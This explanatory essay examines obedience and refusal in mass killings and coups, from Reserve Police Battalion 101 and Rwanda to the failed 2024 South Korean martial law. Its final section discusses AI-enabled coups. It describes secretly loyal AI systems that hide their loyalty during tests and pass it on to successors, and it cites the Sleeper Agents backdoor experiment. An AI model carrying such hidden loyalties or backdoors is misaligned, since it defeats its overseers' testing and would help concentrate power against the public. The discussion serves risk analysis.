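In Milgram's obedience experiments, volunteers obeyed most often when he divided the work of giving a "learner" electric shocks. When they only read out the questions and another person pressed the switches, 37 of 40 stayed to the end, even though they knew what the shocks were supposed to do. In a version where volunteers had to touch the learner themselves, 12 of 40 stayed to the end. Division of labour makes organisations productive, but it can also leave each member of a killing organisation with a job that seems almost harmless, such as typing a list or driving a train.

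The comparison is imperfect, because a volunteer who wanted to stop the shocks had to challenge a fellow teacher as well as the scientist. Later laboratory work also supports the idea. *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* reports that people who gave real electric shocks felt less responsible and had less empathy for the victim's pain when they were following orders than when they could choose. Only 27 of the roughly 800 volunteers its author had tested disobeyed. People have also behaved less honestly when they delegated a task to a machine. But the shocks in the later work were bearable and the volunteers knew a university was supervising, so the experiments may be weak evidence about killing.

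Dividing the task of killing among several people makes it easier, but is not essential. In Rwanda, many people killed with machetes and clubs, and they often knew their victims.

### Reserve Police Battalion 101

Historians have studied Reserve Police Battalion 101, a German unit of the Second World War, especially closely because its members had an unusually clear chance to refuse. The battalion had about 500 men, mostly middle-aged reservists from Hamburg whom the army considered too old to serve. On 13 July 1942, near the Polish village of Józefów, their commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, told them with tears in his eyes that they had to round up the Jewish inhabitants, set aside the men who could work and shoot everyone else. He then said that any of the older men who did not feel up to it could step out.

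One man came forward, and his captain began to berate him until Trapp intervened. About a dozen took up the offer. The rest of the battalion rounded up and shot about 1,500 people that day, mostly women, children and the elderly. The shooters walked into the woods beside their victims. Once the shooting began, more of the men asked for other duties, hid or missed on purpose. The historian Christopher Browning estimates in *Ordinary Men* (1992) that 10 to 20 per cent of those assigned to shoot avoided doing so.

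By the end of 1943 the battalion had shot at least 38,000 Jews and put about 45,000 more on trains to the death camp at Treblinka. That is about 166 victims for each policeman, far more than the average in Rwanda, though many others ran the trains and the gas chambers. After Józefów, the battalion's officers divided the work differently. SS auxiliaries recruited from Soviet prisoners of war did much of the shooting at the next massacre, and the policemen often just cleared ghettos and guarded the way to the station. Browning thinks this made the job much easier for them.

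Browning's main explanation for why so few refused is conformity. A man who refused left a horrible job to his comrades and risked being shunned by the only people he could rely on in an occupied country. Most of those who refused said they were too weak to kill, which avoided suggesting that the others were doing wrong. Browning also gives some weight to careerism, deference to authority, the brutality of the war and years of propaganda.

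Daniel Goldhagen used many of the same records in *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996) but argued that German culture had long contained an "eliminationist" antisemitism, and that the policemen killed because they thought Jews deserved to die. They knew they could refuse, and few did. Without being ordered to, some volunteered for later hunts, tormented victims before shooting them and posed for photographs.

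Most of what we know comes from what the policemen told prosecutors in the 1960s. German law treated killing out of racial hatred as murder, so a man who admitted hating Jews made his legal position worse. Browning's sources therefore probably understate the men's antisemitism. To correct for this, Goldhagen disregarded statements in which the men excused themselves unless other evidence supported those statements, but this removed much of the evidence that could have counted against his argument.

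Killers who were not German provide a better test. The battalion included about a dozen men from Luxembourg, who seem to have behaved much like the others, and Ukrainian, Latvian and Lithuanian auxiliaries killed Jews in large numbers. So a specifically German tradition of antisemitism can't have been necessary, and Browning has the stronger argument on that point. But antisemitism in general may have mattered a great deal, since many of the auxiliaries had grown up with it too.

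### Loyalty in battle

Unlike soldiers in battle, Browning's policemen faced almost no danger from the people they shot. The argument that loyalty to comrades keeps soldiers fighting is older than Browning's work. Ardant du Picq, a French colonel who died in the Franco-Prussian War in 1870, thought that terror is the central experience of combat and that the main problem of tactics is to keep men together despite it. He thought that men who knew and trusted each other would attack where braver men who were strangers to each other would not.

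In 1948 the sociologists Edward Shils and Morris Janowitz reached a similar conclusion from interviews with German prisoners of war. They argued that German soldiers had kept fighting long after defeat was certain mainly because of ties to their squad, and that political belief mattered much less. The historian Omer Bartov objected that losses on the eastern front were so heavy that squads rarely lasted long, yet the army there fought on for years. He put more weight on Nazi ideology and brutal discipline.

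Bartov's objection is serious, but men can become attached to new comrades within days when their lives depend on each other. Such loyalty seems to keep people at a task once they are in it. It can't explain what the task is, because a close-knit squad may be just as good at avoiding a fight as at fighting one.

### Fear and the Rwandan killers

In the Second World War, German courts-martial had at least 15,000 of their own soldiers executed, while the United States executed one man for desertion. Both armies fought on, so the threat of death is not the only way to keep soldiers fighting. That threat explains even less about the killing of civilians. Defendants in post-war trials often said that they would have been shot for refusing to kill Jews, but Browning notes that none of them could document a case of this happening.

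The threat was more credible in Rwanda, where militias and soldiers killed thousands of Hutu who opposed the genocide. In 2002 Straus interviewed 210 convicted men in 15 prisons, all of whom had confessed. Shaw's review of the resulting book, *The Order of Genocide* (2007), reports that most had joined mainly because they feared violence from other Hutu. Local organisers were reacting more to the civil war against Tutsi-led rebels and to the assassination of the president on 6 April 1994. They recruited by household, which helps explain why the typical attacker was in his thirties rather than a teenager.

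Straus also used the interviews to estimate how many people took part. An average attack included 22 people from one *cellule*, the smallest administrative unit, and genocide took place in about 5,852 *cellules*, which gives 128,744 attackers. The groups' membership changed over time, so Straus raised the average to between 30 and 35. After adding 10,000 soldiers and militiamen and subtracting some attackers for areas with fewer attacks, he estimated a total of 175,000 to 210,000. This is close to the roughly 230,000 people whom Nyseth Nzitatira and colleagues found in the court records. Other estimates reach 423,000 and 510,000, but they are based on less precise court data.

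Most of these people may have killed nobody. Straus's interviewees admitted to an average of 0.7 victims each. At that rate, 180,000 ordinary participants would have killed about 126,000 of the at least 500,000 people who died, and another 20,000 soldiers, militiamen and zealots would have killed the rest. Straus offers these numbers only as an illustration, and prisoners have good reason to understate what they did. Only one of the 210 interviewees said that he had attacked alone, and people in a group who never strike anyone still make the killing possible when they block a road or search a field.

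The evidence on fear has a similar weakness, since "they would have killed me" is an excuse as well as an explanation. Straus lists motives among the answers that prisoners were most likely to distort. His sample also left out many of the worst killers, who were dead, abroad or awaiting trial elsewhere. *Listening to the Perpetrators of Genocide* (Caspar, 2024) found that most former perpetrators in Rwanda and Cambodia said they had simply followed orders. In Cambodia, other people volunteered this excuse on their behalf.

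Straus's estimate also means that 14 to 17 per cent of adult Hutu men took part. About five in six did not, so staying out was usually possible, even if it was dangerous for a man the organisers had singled out. Many who would rather have stayed at home probably joined out of fear, but the threats had to come from people who were less reluctant.

### Ideology and the radio

One way to measure the effect of ideology is to find people who heard more propaganda than their neighbours for reasons unrelated to their views. The Rwandan station RTLM called Tutsi cockroaches and urged its listeners to exterminate them. Rwanda is so hilly that a ridge can block the signal to one village and leave the next with good reception. Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, used this to compare 1,065 villages, with the equation

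log(h) = βr + controls + commune effect + error

where h is the number of people prosecuted for violence in a village, r is the share of the village that the signal reached and β is the effect of reception. A commune was a district of several villages, and the commune effect means that each village is compared only with others nearby. The controls include altitude and distance from the transmitter, because the station's founders may have chosen sites near likely supporters. What remains is mostly the accident of which hills stand in the way.

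Villages with about 23 percentage points more radio coverage (one standard deviation) had 12 to 13 per cent more people prosecuted. Yanagizawa-Drott calculates that the broadcasts accounted for about 51,000 participants, or 10 per cent of the total. Among militia members, the broadcasts accounted for 6,000 participants where the signal arrived and 16,000 in neighbouring villages, probably because listeners recruited others. A station that did not call for genocide had no such effect.

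Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, objects that reception is not the same as listening. People in the region carried radios to the fields and visited neighbours to hear the news. About 34 per cent of Rwandan households owned a radio, while by Yanagizawa-Drott's measure only about 20 per cent of the population had reception. Danning also tested whether reception helps to predict violence. The full model correctly identified the more violent of two villages 64.4 per cent of the time, compared with 64.5 per cent without the radio data. Another researcher who analysed the same data by commune found no significant effect.

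These criticisms weaken the estimate less than they seem to. If reception is a noisy measure of listening, the true effect is probably larger than the estimate. Half of the villages had a signal in no more than a tenth of their area, so even a real effect would do little to improve predictions. Comparing whole communes ignores the differences between neighbouring villages that the method depends on. Danning's stronger criticism is that the measurement errors may vary with the terrain, for example if people in some valleys regularly worked on hillsides with a better signal. That could bias the result in either direction.

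The figure of 51,000 is also doubtful because it is based on about 509,000 prosecutions, more than twice the number of people whom Nyseth Nzitatira and colleagues count as guilty of violence. The 10 per cent share may be more accurate. In *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2007), Straus also rejects the idea that RTLM was a primary cause but finds that it had some effect in certain conditions. He points out that its most extreme broadcasts came after most of the killing.

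Even the effect that Yanagizawa-Drott found may not have come from ideological belief. RTLM also let listeners know that the government would not punish killing or looting, and that it would treat Hutu who refused to take part as accomplices of the enemy. People who did not hate Tutsi could have acted on that information. Ideology probably had more influence through what people already believed. In *Rwanda's Ordinary Killers*, McDoom argues that mass participation required both a widespread belief that the war was an attempt to restore Tutsi rule and the state's commitment to the killing.

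### Material gain

Far more Rwandans looted than killed. Nyseth Nzitatira and colleagues estimate that courts found between 618,000 and 654,000 people guilty only of property crimes. Some killers spoke openly about the rewards. One told the journalist Jean Hatzfeld that killing was "more productive than raising crops", especially for a man with little land.

But the same records suggest that greed was not the main motive for violence. Only about one in five people convicted of violent offences were also convicted of a property crime. The courts must have missed many thefts, and some killers may have hoped for land they never got. Still, most looters killed no one, so the wish for a neighbour's cattle or roofing doesn't explain why other people killed.

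### How the explanations fit together

The sociologist Siniša Malešević argues in *The Rise of Organised Brutality* (2017) and other books that large-scale violence depends on organisational capacity, ideology and small-group solidarity working together. He thinks people are mostly reluctant to fight and bad at it, so an organisation has to recruit, equip and direct them, and penalise those who hold back. Ideology gives them a justification. But few people will kill or die for an institution as such, so armies and states attach their aims to the loyalties people already feel towards friends, relatives and comrades. For example, they train recruits in small units and speak of the nation as a family.

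This explains both main cases better than any single motive does. Trapp's policemen belonged to a state organisation, had lived under Nazi propaganda for nine years and did not want to let each other down. In Rwanda, the administration reached every hillside, the war made it plausible to call Tutsi civilians enemies, and men joined alongside neighbours and relatives. In one area McDoom studied, the killing began almost two weeks after the president's assassination but only a day after his successor visited, and most of the local Tutsi were dead within four days.

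The weakness of Malešević's theory is that it is hard to disprove, because nearly every large massacre involves an organisation, a justification and some solidarity. He also offers no way to measure how much of one can make up for a lack of another. Straus's research included Giti, the only commune under government control where genocide did not take place. The rebels' arrival in a neighbouring commune interrupted the escalation before the killing could spread. This suggests that hostile beliefs are not enough to cause genocide when local organisers lose control, but it is only one case.

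If Malešević is broadly right, a leader can carry out mass killing with fairly few believers, as long as an organisation and its small groups bring in everyone else. But the leader then depends on those groups. The loyalty that kept most of Trapp's men shooting can also lead a whole unit to disobey, as when soldiers refuse to fire on a crowd.

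## How refusal and rival coalitions limit leaders

A leader can lose power without a military defeat if soldiers refuse to fire on a crowd. The *power to refuse* is the ability of soldiers, officials and workers to stop a leader's plan by not carrying it out. Such refusals have brought down governments with large, well-armed forces, sometimes within days. But leaders can buy off the people they most need, replace those who refuse and hide the refusal from everyone else. A rival coalition sometimes stops a leader when nobody in the leader's own coalition does.

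### Why rulers need people to obey them

In *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude*, written around 1548, Étienne de La Boétie asked why a million people would obey one man, often a weak and cowardly one. He pointed out that a tyrant has only two eyes and two hands, so he needs some of his subjects to spy on and beat the others. La Boétie concluded that people don't have to attack a tyrant, because he falls once they stop supporting him.

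Later in the essay, La Boétie explains why this seldom happens. Five or six people have influence over the tyrant and share his plunder. Six hundred more profit under them, and under those six hundred, another six thousand profit from running provinces and handling money. Almost as many people end up gaining from the tyranny as would gain from freedom. He thought this chain protected a tyrant far better than guards did, since guards had killed more Roman emperors than they had saved.

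Two centuries later the Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of the First Principles of Government*, agreed that the governed are always stronger than their governors, and concluded that all government rests on opinion. A sultan of Egypt might drive his unarmed subjects like animals, but he had to lead his mamluks, the soldiers who kept him in power, "like men, by their opinion". Hume argued that fear alone could not be enough, because one man can hurt very few people with his own hands. Subjects fear a tyrant because of what they believe about him or what they presume others believe.

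The American political scientist Gene Sharp turned this idea into a strategy for resistance movements. *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle* (Sharp, 1990) lists six sources of a ruler's power: authority, people who obey, their skills, their habits and beliefs, material resources, and the ability to punish. All six depend on cooperation. Even punishment requires police and soldiers, who can also disobey. Sharp argues that refusal has to be widespread and continue despite punishment, and that it usually needs churches, unions, towns or other independent groups to organise it. Without them, a united government can deal with its opponents one at a time.

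Martin (1989) objects in *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power* that societies don't divide neatly into rulers and subjects. In a bureaucracy, nearly everyone has both superiors and subordinates. Workers who could paralyse a government by walking out may differ in pay, status and ethnicity, and some may have taken part in repression. Technology also matters, since a community that can feed and shelter itself can hold out longer. Martin still thinks Sharp's theory is more useful to activists than theories that explain everything by social structures.

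Refusal also does little to protect people whose cooperation a ruler doesn't need. A ruler depends on the people he wants to tax or put to work, so they have something to withhold, but he doesn't depend on people he wants to kill. In a mass killing, the people with the power to refuse are mostly those who would be in danger only if they used it. The Tutsi of Rwanda could not have stopped the genocide by refusing to cooperate, but the people whom the organisers recruited as attackers could have.

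### Why a small coalition is cheap to keep

*Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) offers a modern counterpart to La Boétie's chain of profiteers. It distinguishes the selectorate (of size S), the people who have some say in choosing a leader, from the winning coalition (of size W), the smallest group whose support the leader needs to stay in power. The winning coalition may be millions of voters in a democracy, or a few hundred officers, officials and businessmen in a dictatorship.

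Suppose a ruler has $1 billion to spend. If his coalition has 1,000 members, he can give each of them $1 million. If it has 10 million, he can give each only $100, so he would do better to spend the money on roads or courts if these are worth more than $100 to each member. The theory therefore predicts that leaders with small coalitions will hand out private rewards and leaders with large ones will provide public goods. It assumes that leaders care mainly about staying in office, so the predicted difference does not depend on their characters.

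Small coalitions can also be very loyal. A speaker in Harvard Growth Lab's *#DevTalks* says a leader has to pay his supporters just enough that they would not do better by defecting to a rival. Suppose a ruler needs 1,000 supporters (W) from a pool of 100,000 (S), and a rival who took power would pick his own 1,000 at random. A defector would have a 1 in 100 chance of being picked. If the rival gave each supporter $1 million, defecting would be worth $10,000 on average. A ruler with the same $1 billion to spend could keep all 1,000 supporters for slightly more than $10 million and have nearly $990 million left. A general who could bring a tank division with him would have better odds, so a real ruler would have to pay some people far more than others.

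The winning coalition is different from the minimum coalition for a plan. A dictator may need only a few hundred satisfied people to stay in office, but thousands of soldiers and police to clear a city of protesters. He can't make all those soldiers and police rich, and they may be the ones who refuse.

### The arithmetic of refusal

Suppose a plan needs fifty units, such as battalions, police forces and ministries, and each independently has a 95 per cent chance of doing its part. The plan then has about an 8 per cent chance of success (0.95⁵⁰). If it needed only five units, the chance would be about 77 per cent (0.95⁵). To do as well with fifty, the leader would need each unit to be 99.5 per cent reliable. Replacing 45 of the fifty with machines that never refuse would also raise the chance of success to about 77 per cent.

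This exaggerates the power to refuse, because it assumes that losing any one unit ruins the plan. If the leader has 55 units and needs only 50, up to five can refuse without ruining the plan, and the chance of success rises from 8 to about 94 per cent. Refusal is most powerful where a leader can't find substitutes, for instance among the engineers who know how to run a country's power grid.

Real units also watch each other, so their decisions are not independent. In the extreme case, all fifty comply on 95 days out of a hundred and all refuse on the other five. Each unit is as reliable as before, but the plan succeeds 95 per cent of the time, even if it needs all fifty. Spare units don't help on the other five days, because they refuse too. A leader whose soldiers copy each other is therefore safer on most days than the first calculation suggests, but when he fails he may lose the whole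 army at once.

Refusal can spread even among strangers. In Milgram's experiments, few volunteers went on to the highest voltage after two fellow "teachers" had refused. Obedience also depends heavily on what is ordered. Soldiers who would guard a television station without complaint may not be willing to shoot people who look like their neighbours, so a leader can lose an army's obedience by asking for too much.

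### Coups as contests over expectations

Officers have the most reason to watch each other during a coup. In *Seizing Power*, Naunihal Singh studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, about half of which failed, and drew on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants. He argues that a coup is a coordination game, in which each officer wants to do what the others are doing, rather than a battle won by the stronger side or an election won by the more popular one. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* notes that Singh builds on Chwe's work on common knowledge.

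On this theory, plotters win by making their victory look inevitable. Singh calls this "making a fact". According to a review in Australian Outlook, it means bluffing senior officers into believing that most of the army has already changed sides. The officers then join to avoid being on the losing side, which makes the claim true. This is why plotters rush to seize the main broadcaster. In On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition*, Singh explains that Twitter spreads information well but privately, whereas people who hear a broadcast know that everyone else has heard it too.

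Singh thinks the plotters in Turkey in 2016 made serious mistakes in their use of television. They had a newsreader read out an anonymous statement, which suggested that no general was confident enough to appear on air. They also failed to shut down CNN Türk, which President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan used to appeal to the public. In Spain in 1981, King Juan Carlos went on television in his military uniform to oppose a coup, and Singh credits that broadcast with defeating it.

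Coups led by senior officers succeed more often than those led by junior ones. Singh sees this as support for his theory, because a general can more easily persuade others that the army is behind him. But generals also command more troops, so the pattern also fits the view that coups are battles. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* cites a 1967 coup attempt in Ghana. In line with Singh's theory, the plotters created enough confusion to discourage senior officers from opposing them, but loyal mid-level officers arrested them anyway. Some officers evidently act on loyalty whatever they expect others to do.

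Expectations can also protect a government that its own officers dislike. *Coordination, Learning, and Coups* models officers who want to join a coup only if others do, and who all know whether the government has survived earlier attempts. Once it has survived one, they may never rebel, however dissatisfied they become, because each expects the rest to stay loyal.

### Three crackdowns that failed

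A leader who orders soldiers against civilians has the same problem as a plotter, since each unit has to guess whether the others will obey. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig in East Germany. Some 8,000 police, soldiers and factory militiamen were waiting, though some militiamen had stayed away. A militia commander had written in the local newspaper that his men were ready to defend socialism, with weapons if necessary, and hospitals had prepared for casualties. That afternoon six well-known local people, including the conductor Kurt Masur and three Communist Party officials, appealed over the city's loudspeakers for calm and dialogue. The acting local party leader telephoned Berlin for instructions but got no clear answer. Faced with a far larger crowd than anyone had planned for, he let it pass, a month before the Berlin Wall opened.

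The leaders of the August 1991 coup against Soviet President Mikhail Gorbachev included the defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB, the Soviet security service, who together formally commanded nearly all the armed force in the country. They held Gorbachev at his holiday home and sent tanks into Moscow, but did not arrest Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of the Russian republic. Yeltsin denounced the coup from on top of a tank outside the Russian parliament, and the state television news showed it. When the plotters prepared to storm the building, officers of the KGB's Alpha commando unit declined to attack, and senior air force and airborne commanders also held back. Three protesters died before the defence minister withdrew the troops on the third day.

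Singh's theory explains this well. Comparing the two sides' weapons would have predicted the wrong outcome, and the plotters' own broadcaster showed every officer in the country that somebody was defying the plotters. But the plotters also hesitated to order a massacre, so the coup doesn't show what their troops would have done if the plotters had been determined to carry one out.

South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television at 10:28 p.m. on 3 December 2024. Diritti Comparati's *Failed Self-Coup Attempt in South Korea* calls this a self-coup, in which a leader already in office illegally disables other parts of the state to increase his own power. The law let parliament cancel martial law by a majority vote, so Yoon had to stop its members from meeting. The constitutional law blog I-CONnect reports that about 1,900 police blocked the entrances to parliament and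 that more than 200 soldiers arrived at around midnight. Some members climbed over the walls, and at about 1 a.m. the 190 who had got in voted unanimously to end martial law.

The Constitutional Court later removed Yoon from office. Its ruling, which Korea Pro's *Full text* (2025) gives in English, found that he had told the special forces to break down the doors and drag people out before enough members arrived for a vote. Soldiers broke windows to get into the building but did not carry out the rest of the order. The court concluded that the vote was possible only because of public resistance and "the passive execution of duties by the military and police". One colonel, Cho Sung-hyun, testified that he had told reinforcements to wait on the far side of a bridge. Hardly anyone openly mutinied, but soldiers and police did their jobs slowly, which was enough because the plan had only a couple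 of hours to work.

In February 2026, a Seoul court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for insurrection (Connor, 2026, *South Korean court hands life sentence to ex-president Yoon*). Han (2026), a Korean journalist who reviewed the trials two years after martial law, reports that the judges found Yoon had not planned carefully and had tried to limit the use of force. If so, soldiers may have held back partly because their orders were half-hearted, and not only because they refused to obey. Yoon denies ordering any violence and has appealed. The appeal court is due to rule on 26 January 2027.

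The trials may also affect how soldiers and police respond to such orders in future. The same court gave the defence minister 30 years, the national police chief 12 and the head of the parliament's guards three. Officers in the next crisis will know that obeying can be more dangerous than refusing. Yoon's bodyguards seem to have learned this in January 2025. Early that month they turned away investigators who had come to arrest him, but most stood aside when the investigators returned twelve days later. Kim (2026), in *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*, reports that his use of the guards was one of the offences behind a seven-year sentence that is now final.

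Another of Yoon's plans met much less resistance. On 4 December 2026 an appeal court reduced his sentence for sending drones over Pyongyang in about October 2024 from 30 years to 23. The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026) and Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026) report that the aim was to provoke North Korea and create a pretext for martial law. The secret drone flight went ahead, and it needed far fewer people than closing down a parliament. This fits the idea that refusal is less likely to stop a plan that needs fewer people, though few of those involved may have known what the flight was for.

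### Why troops fired in Beijing

The Chinese government also met refusal in 1989. On 20 May, it declared martial law against the protests centred on Tiananmen Square. Crowds surrounded the first troops on the roads into Beijing, argued with them and brought them food, and the troops pulled back. Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Group Army, refused to lead it against the protesters. His superiors replaced him, and a court martial later sent him to prison for five years. On the night of 3 June, his former army was among the units that shot their way into the city. The government put the death toll at 200 to 300, while other estimates run from several hundred to several thousand.

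The Chinese leadership had time and spare units, which explains the difference better than the willingness of individual soldiers does. A general openly refused in Beijing, while soldiers in Seoul broke into parliament as ordered. But the Chinese leadership had two weeks to recover from its first failure, and it used them to bring in well over 100,000 troops from many parts of the country. Officers isolated the soldiers and told them they were putting down a counter-revolutionary riot. Yoon had less than three hours before parliament voted, and the officials in Leipzig had one evening.

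Soldiers in Moscow and Seoul could also disobey one authority while following another. Yeltsin had won an election two months before the coup, and South Korea's parliament had a clear legal right to end martial law. In Beijing, Deng Xiaoping had pushed aside the party leader Zhao Ziyang, who opposed martial law, so officers with doubts had no one of comparable authority to follow. Leipzig had no rival authority either, but officials there never received a firm order to attack.

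These four cases are famous ones, and they differ in other ways too. For example, the Soviet Union had made clear that its troops would not rescue the East German government, while China's leaders needed no foreign support. The safest conclusion seems to be that one refusal, even by a general, does little against a united leadership that can send other troops.

### How often defections decide the outcome

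In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence for a territory. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time and violent ones 26 per cent. Chenoweth and Stephan argue that nonviolent campaigns attract more people, because almost anyone can join a strike or a march, and that larger crowds are more likely to include friends and relatives of soldiers. In their statistical model, the largest nonviolent campaigns had about a 60 per cent chance of causing defections in the security forces, compared with roughly 10 per cent for the smallest. Campaigns that caused defections were much more likely to succeed.

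This doesn't prove that defections cause success. If Singh is right, officers change sides when they think the government is about to fall, so some defections result from a campaign that is already winning. People may also choose peaceful methods where they expect soldiers to hold back, and movements that the police crush in the first week may be missing from the data. The comparison still makes it hard to believe that the side with more weapons usually wins.

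Nonviolent campaigns have become less successful since then. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth reports that 65 per cent of them succeeded in the 1990s but fewer than 34 per cent did in the decade after 2010, when about 8 per cent of violent campaigns succeeded. Average peak participation in nonviolent campaigns also fell, from 2.7 per cent of the population in the 1990s to 1.3 per cent in the 2010s. Chenoweth adds that movements now rely too much on street protests, which are quick to organise online, and too little on strikes, which hurt a government more. Governments have also learned how to divide movements and keep their own supporters loyal.

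Leaders can keep soldiers loyal by choosing people who have little in common with the crowd. La Boétie, following the Greek historian Xenophon, observed that bad kings hire foreign soldiers because they dare not arm the people they have wronged. In 2011, an uprising by Bahrain's mostly Shia opposition failed even though more than 6 per cent of the population joined it, a far larger share than in most successful campaigns. The Sunni ruling family had filled its security forces with Sunnis, many of them recruited abroad. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates sent more forces to support them.

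### Rival coalitions

A leader whose followers all obey may still have to fear another coalition. Hobbes thought the best protection from violence was a government strong enough to punish anyone who attacked his neighbour. The psychologist Steven Pinker develops this argument in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011). He estimates that war killed an average of 524 people per 100,000 each year in societies without a state. In the twentieth century, he estimates, organised violence killed about 60 per 100,000 each year worldwide, even including genocides and famines that governments caused. In Western Europe, the murder rate fell from dozens per 100,000 in the late Middle Ages to about one. Pinker credits this partly to kings who suppressed feuds between lords, and partly to trade, which made other people more valuable alive than dead.

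If he is right, organised groups commit the worst violence but also prevent a great deal of it. A police force is a coalition that works by making private coalitions, such as gangs and feuding families, too weak to challenge it.

Critics doubt the figures for early societies. The anthropologist Brian Ferguson argues that Pinker's list of prehistoric sites is weighted towards unusually violent ones. Rates for very small groups are also unstable, since one killing a year in a band of 100 people is a rate of 1,000 per 100,000. The evidence for the fall in European murder is much stronger, because court and coroners' records go back centuries.

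It is harder to tell whether war has declined. A few enormous wars account for most of the deaths, so even several quiet decades could be luck. Aaron Clauset calculated in 2018 that the relative peace between states since 1945 would have to last another 100 to 140 years before it clearly differed from the earlier pattern. Recent death tolls from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) make that peace look less secure.

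States have also killed large numbers of people they were supposed to protect. The political scientist R. J. Rummel estimated that governments murdered about 169 million people between 1900 and 1987, not counting deaths in battle. Other scholars think this is much too high, but lower estimates still run to tens of millions. A state that disarms every private group makes its subjects safer from each other, but leaves no one able to resist if the state turns on them. Hobbes accepted that risk because he thought civil war was worse. Rummel's figures make it difficult to accept without another check on the ruler, such as courts, elections or soldiers who might refuse orders.

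When those checks fail, a foreign or rebel army is often the only check left. The Allied armies ended the Holocaust by defeating Germany. Vietnam's invasion drove the Khmer Rouge from power in Cambodia in 1979, and Tutsi-led rebels stopped the genocide in Rwanda by winning the civil war in July 1994. All three arrived after most of the victims were dead, and two had gone to war mainly for other reasons. A rival can also make killing more likely. In Rwanda, the genocide's organisers used the rebels' advance to persuade Hutu that their Tutsi neighbours were enemies.

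Fear of retaliation may prevent wars between states. Hobbes compared kings to gladiators with their weapons pointed and their eyes fixed on each other, but he thought this less miserable than a war of all individuals against each other, because the kings' subjects could get on with their work. Since 1945 no two nuclear powers have fought an all-out war, although India and Pakistan have clashed several times. Deterrence is probably part of the reason, but there is no way to test how much it contributed.

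The power to refuse can also weaken deterrence, since a threat to retaliate works only if the enemy believes that people would carry it out. Yet it can prevent a war that nobody wants. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had no proof that the report was wrong, but he told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the warning.

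## AI in place of soldiers, officials and workers

AI that can do the work of soldiers, officials and workers would let a leader carry out plans with far fewer willing people. Stanislav Petrov could dismiss a false alarm, and Colonel Cho could hold back reinforcements in Seoul, because people were doing those jobs. If machines had done them, the outcome would have depended on how developers had trained the machines. Developers can also train AI systems to refuse, so replacing people would not necessarily end refusal.

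### How a coup could succeed without soldiers

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, April 2025) sets out this worry in detail. It concerns AI systems that surpass top human experts in fields such as weapons design, hacking and political strategy, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. No such systems existed when the report came out, but many researchers and industry leaders thought they could plausibly arrive within five or ten years.

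One danger is an AI workforce that obeys a single leader. Dictators today have to keep earning the loyalty of the people they need, but developers could build AI systems that follow one person's orders. Once such systems ran the army and the administration, strikes and civil disobedience would lose most of their effect. The leader could also do without the allies who had helped him take power, whereas past dictators often purged their allies but always had to replace them with other people.

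Forethought does not expect AI systems to be this loyal by default, since many people would press for military systems that obey the law. But a head of state has a legitimate claim to obedience and can push for it long before thinking of a coup. An army at war might also deploy machines before anyone has settled whom they should obey. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army facing a dangerous rival buys robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody specifies which takes priority if they conflict. President Yoon's order to drag members out of South Korea's parliament created such a conflict between the law and the head of state.

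An AI system could also be secretly loyal to someone outside the chain of command. For example, the head of an AI company could replace its engineers with obedient AI systems and tell them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation could pass the loyalty on to the systems it designs, and an army might eventually buy robots that run on them. The army may test the robots thoroughly, but a system built to hide its loyalty would behave well during tests.

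Researchers have already built crude versions of such systems. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. Still, Forethought judged in 2025 that slipping a hidden loyalty into a prominent system would be very difficult, because the work would take many skilled people and some of them would notice. If AI systems do the work instead, those people will not be there to notice.

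Even without robots in the army, a few people could gain an enormous advantage by keeping the most capable AI to themselves. AI companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them. If AI systems take over AI research and speed it up, a lead of a few months could become very large, and senior managers might be the only people with access to the strongest versions. Forethought estimates that by 2030 a company could afford to run millions or billions of copies of a human-level system, if each copy needed no more computation than a human brain.

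Someone with that advantage might hack into an army's robots or build a separate army in secret. Raising an army has always been slow and visible, because it takes many people and any of them might report it. Automated factories would need far fewer people. A plotter wouldn't need to control every soldier or robot, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army stood aside.

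AI could also help with an ordinary coup. Naunihal Singh argued that plotters win by convincing officers that the coup has already succeeded. If most officers relied on one AI adviser, whoever controlled it could use it to tell them all at once that the coup had broad support. By Singh's reasoning, this would work less well than a television broadcast, because an officer who reads the advice alone can't be sure what the others have read. It might work if the officers all knew that everybody used the same adviser.

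AI might help with a coup whether or not alignment succeeds. A well-aligned system might help because its user told it to, and a misaligned one might help as a step towards taking power itself.

Full automation is the most doubtful part of the argument. A robot army needs people to repair it, load its weapons and keep its power on until machines can do these jobs too, and any of these people could refuse. The number of people needed for a coup would therefore probably shrink gradually, and it would fall to one only if nearly the whole supply chain could run without human workers.

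### Security forces as a link between government and people

Automated police and soldiers could change how a government treats its people even if nobody attempted a coup. A ruler can't badly mistreat the groups that soldiers come from, because the soldiers might overthrow him, stand by while others do, or quietly ignore his orders. Machines weaken this limit because, unlike soldiers, they have no family ties to the people they are used against.

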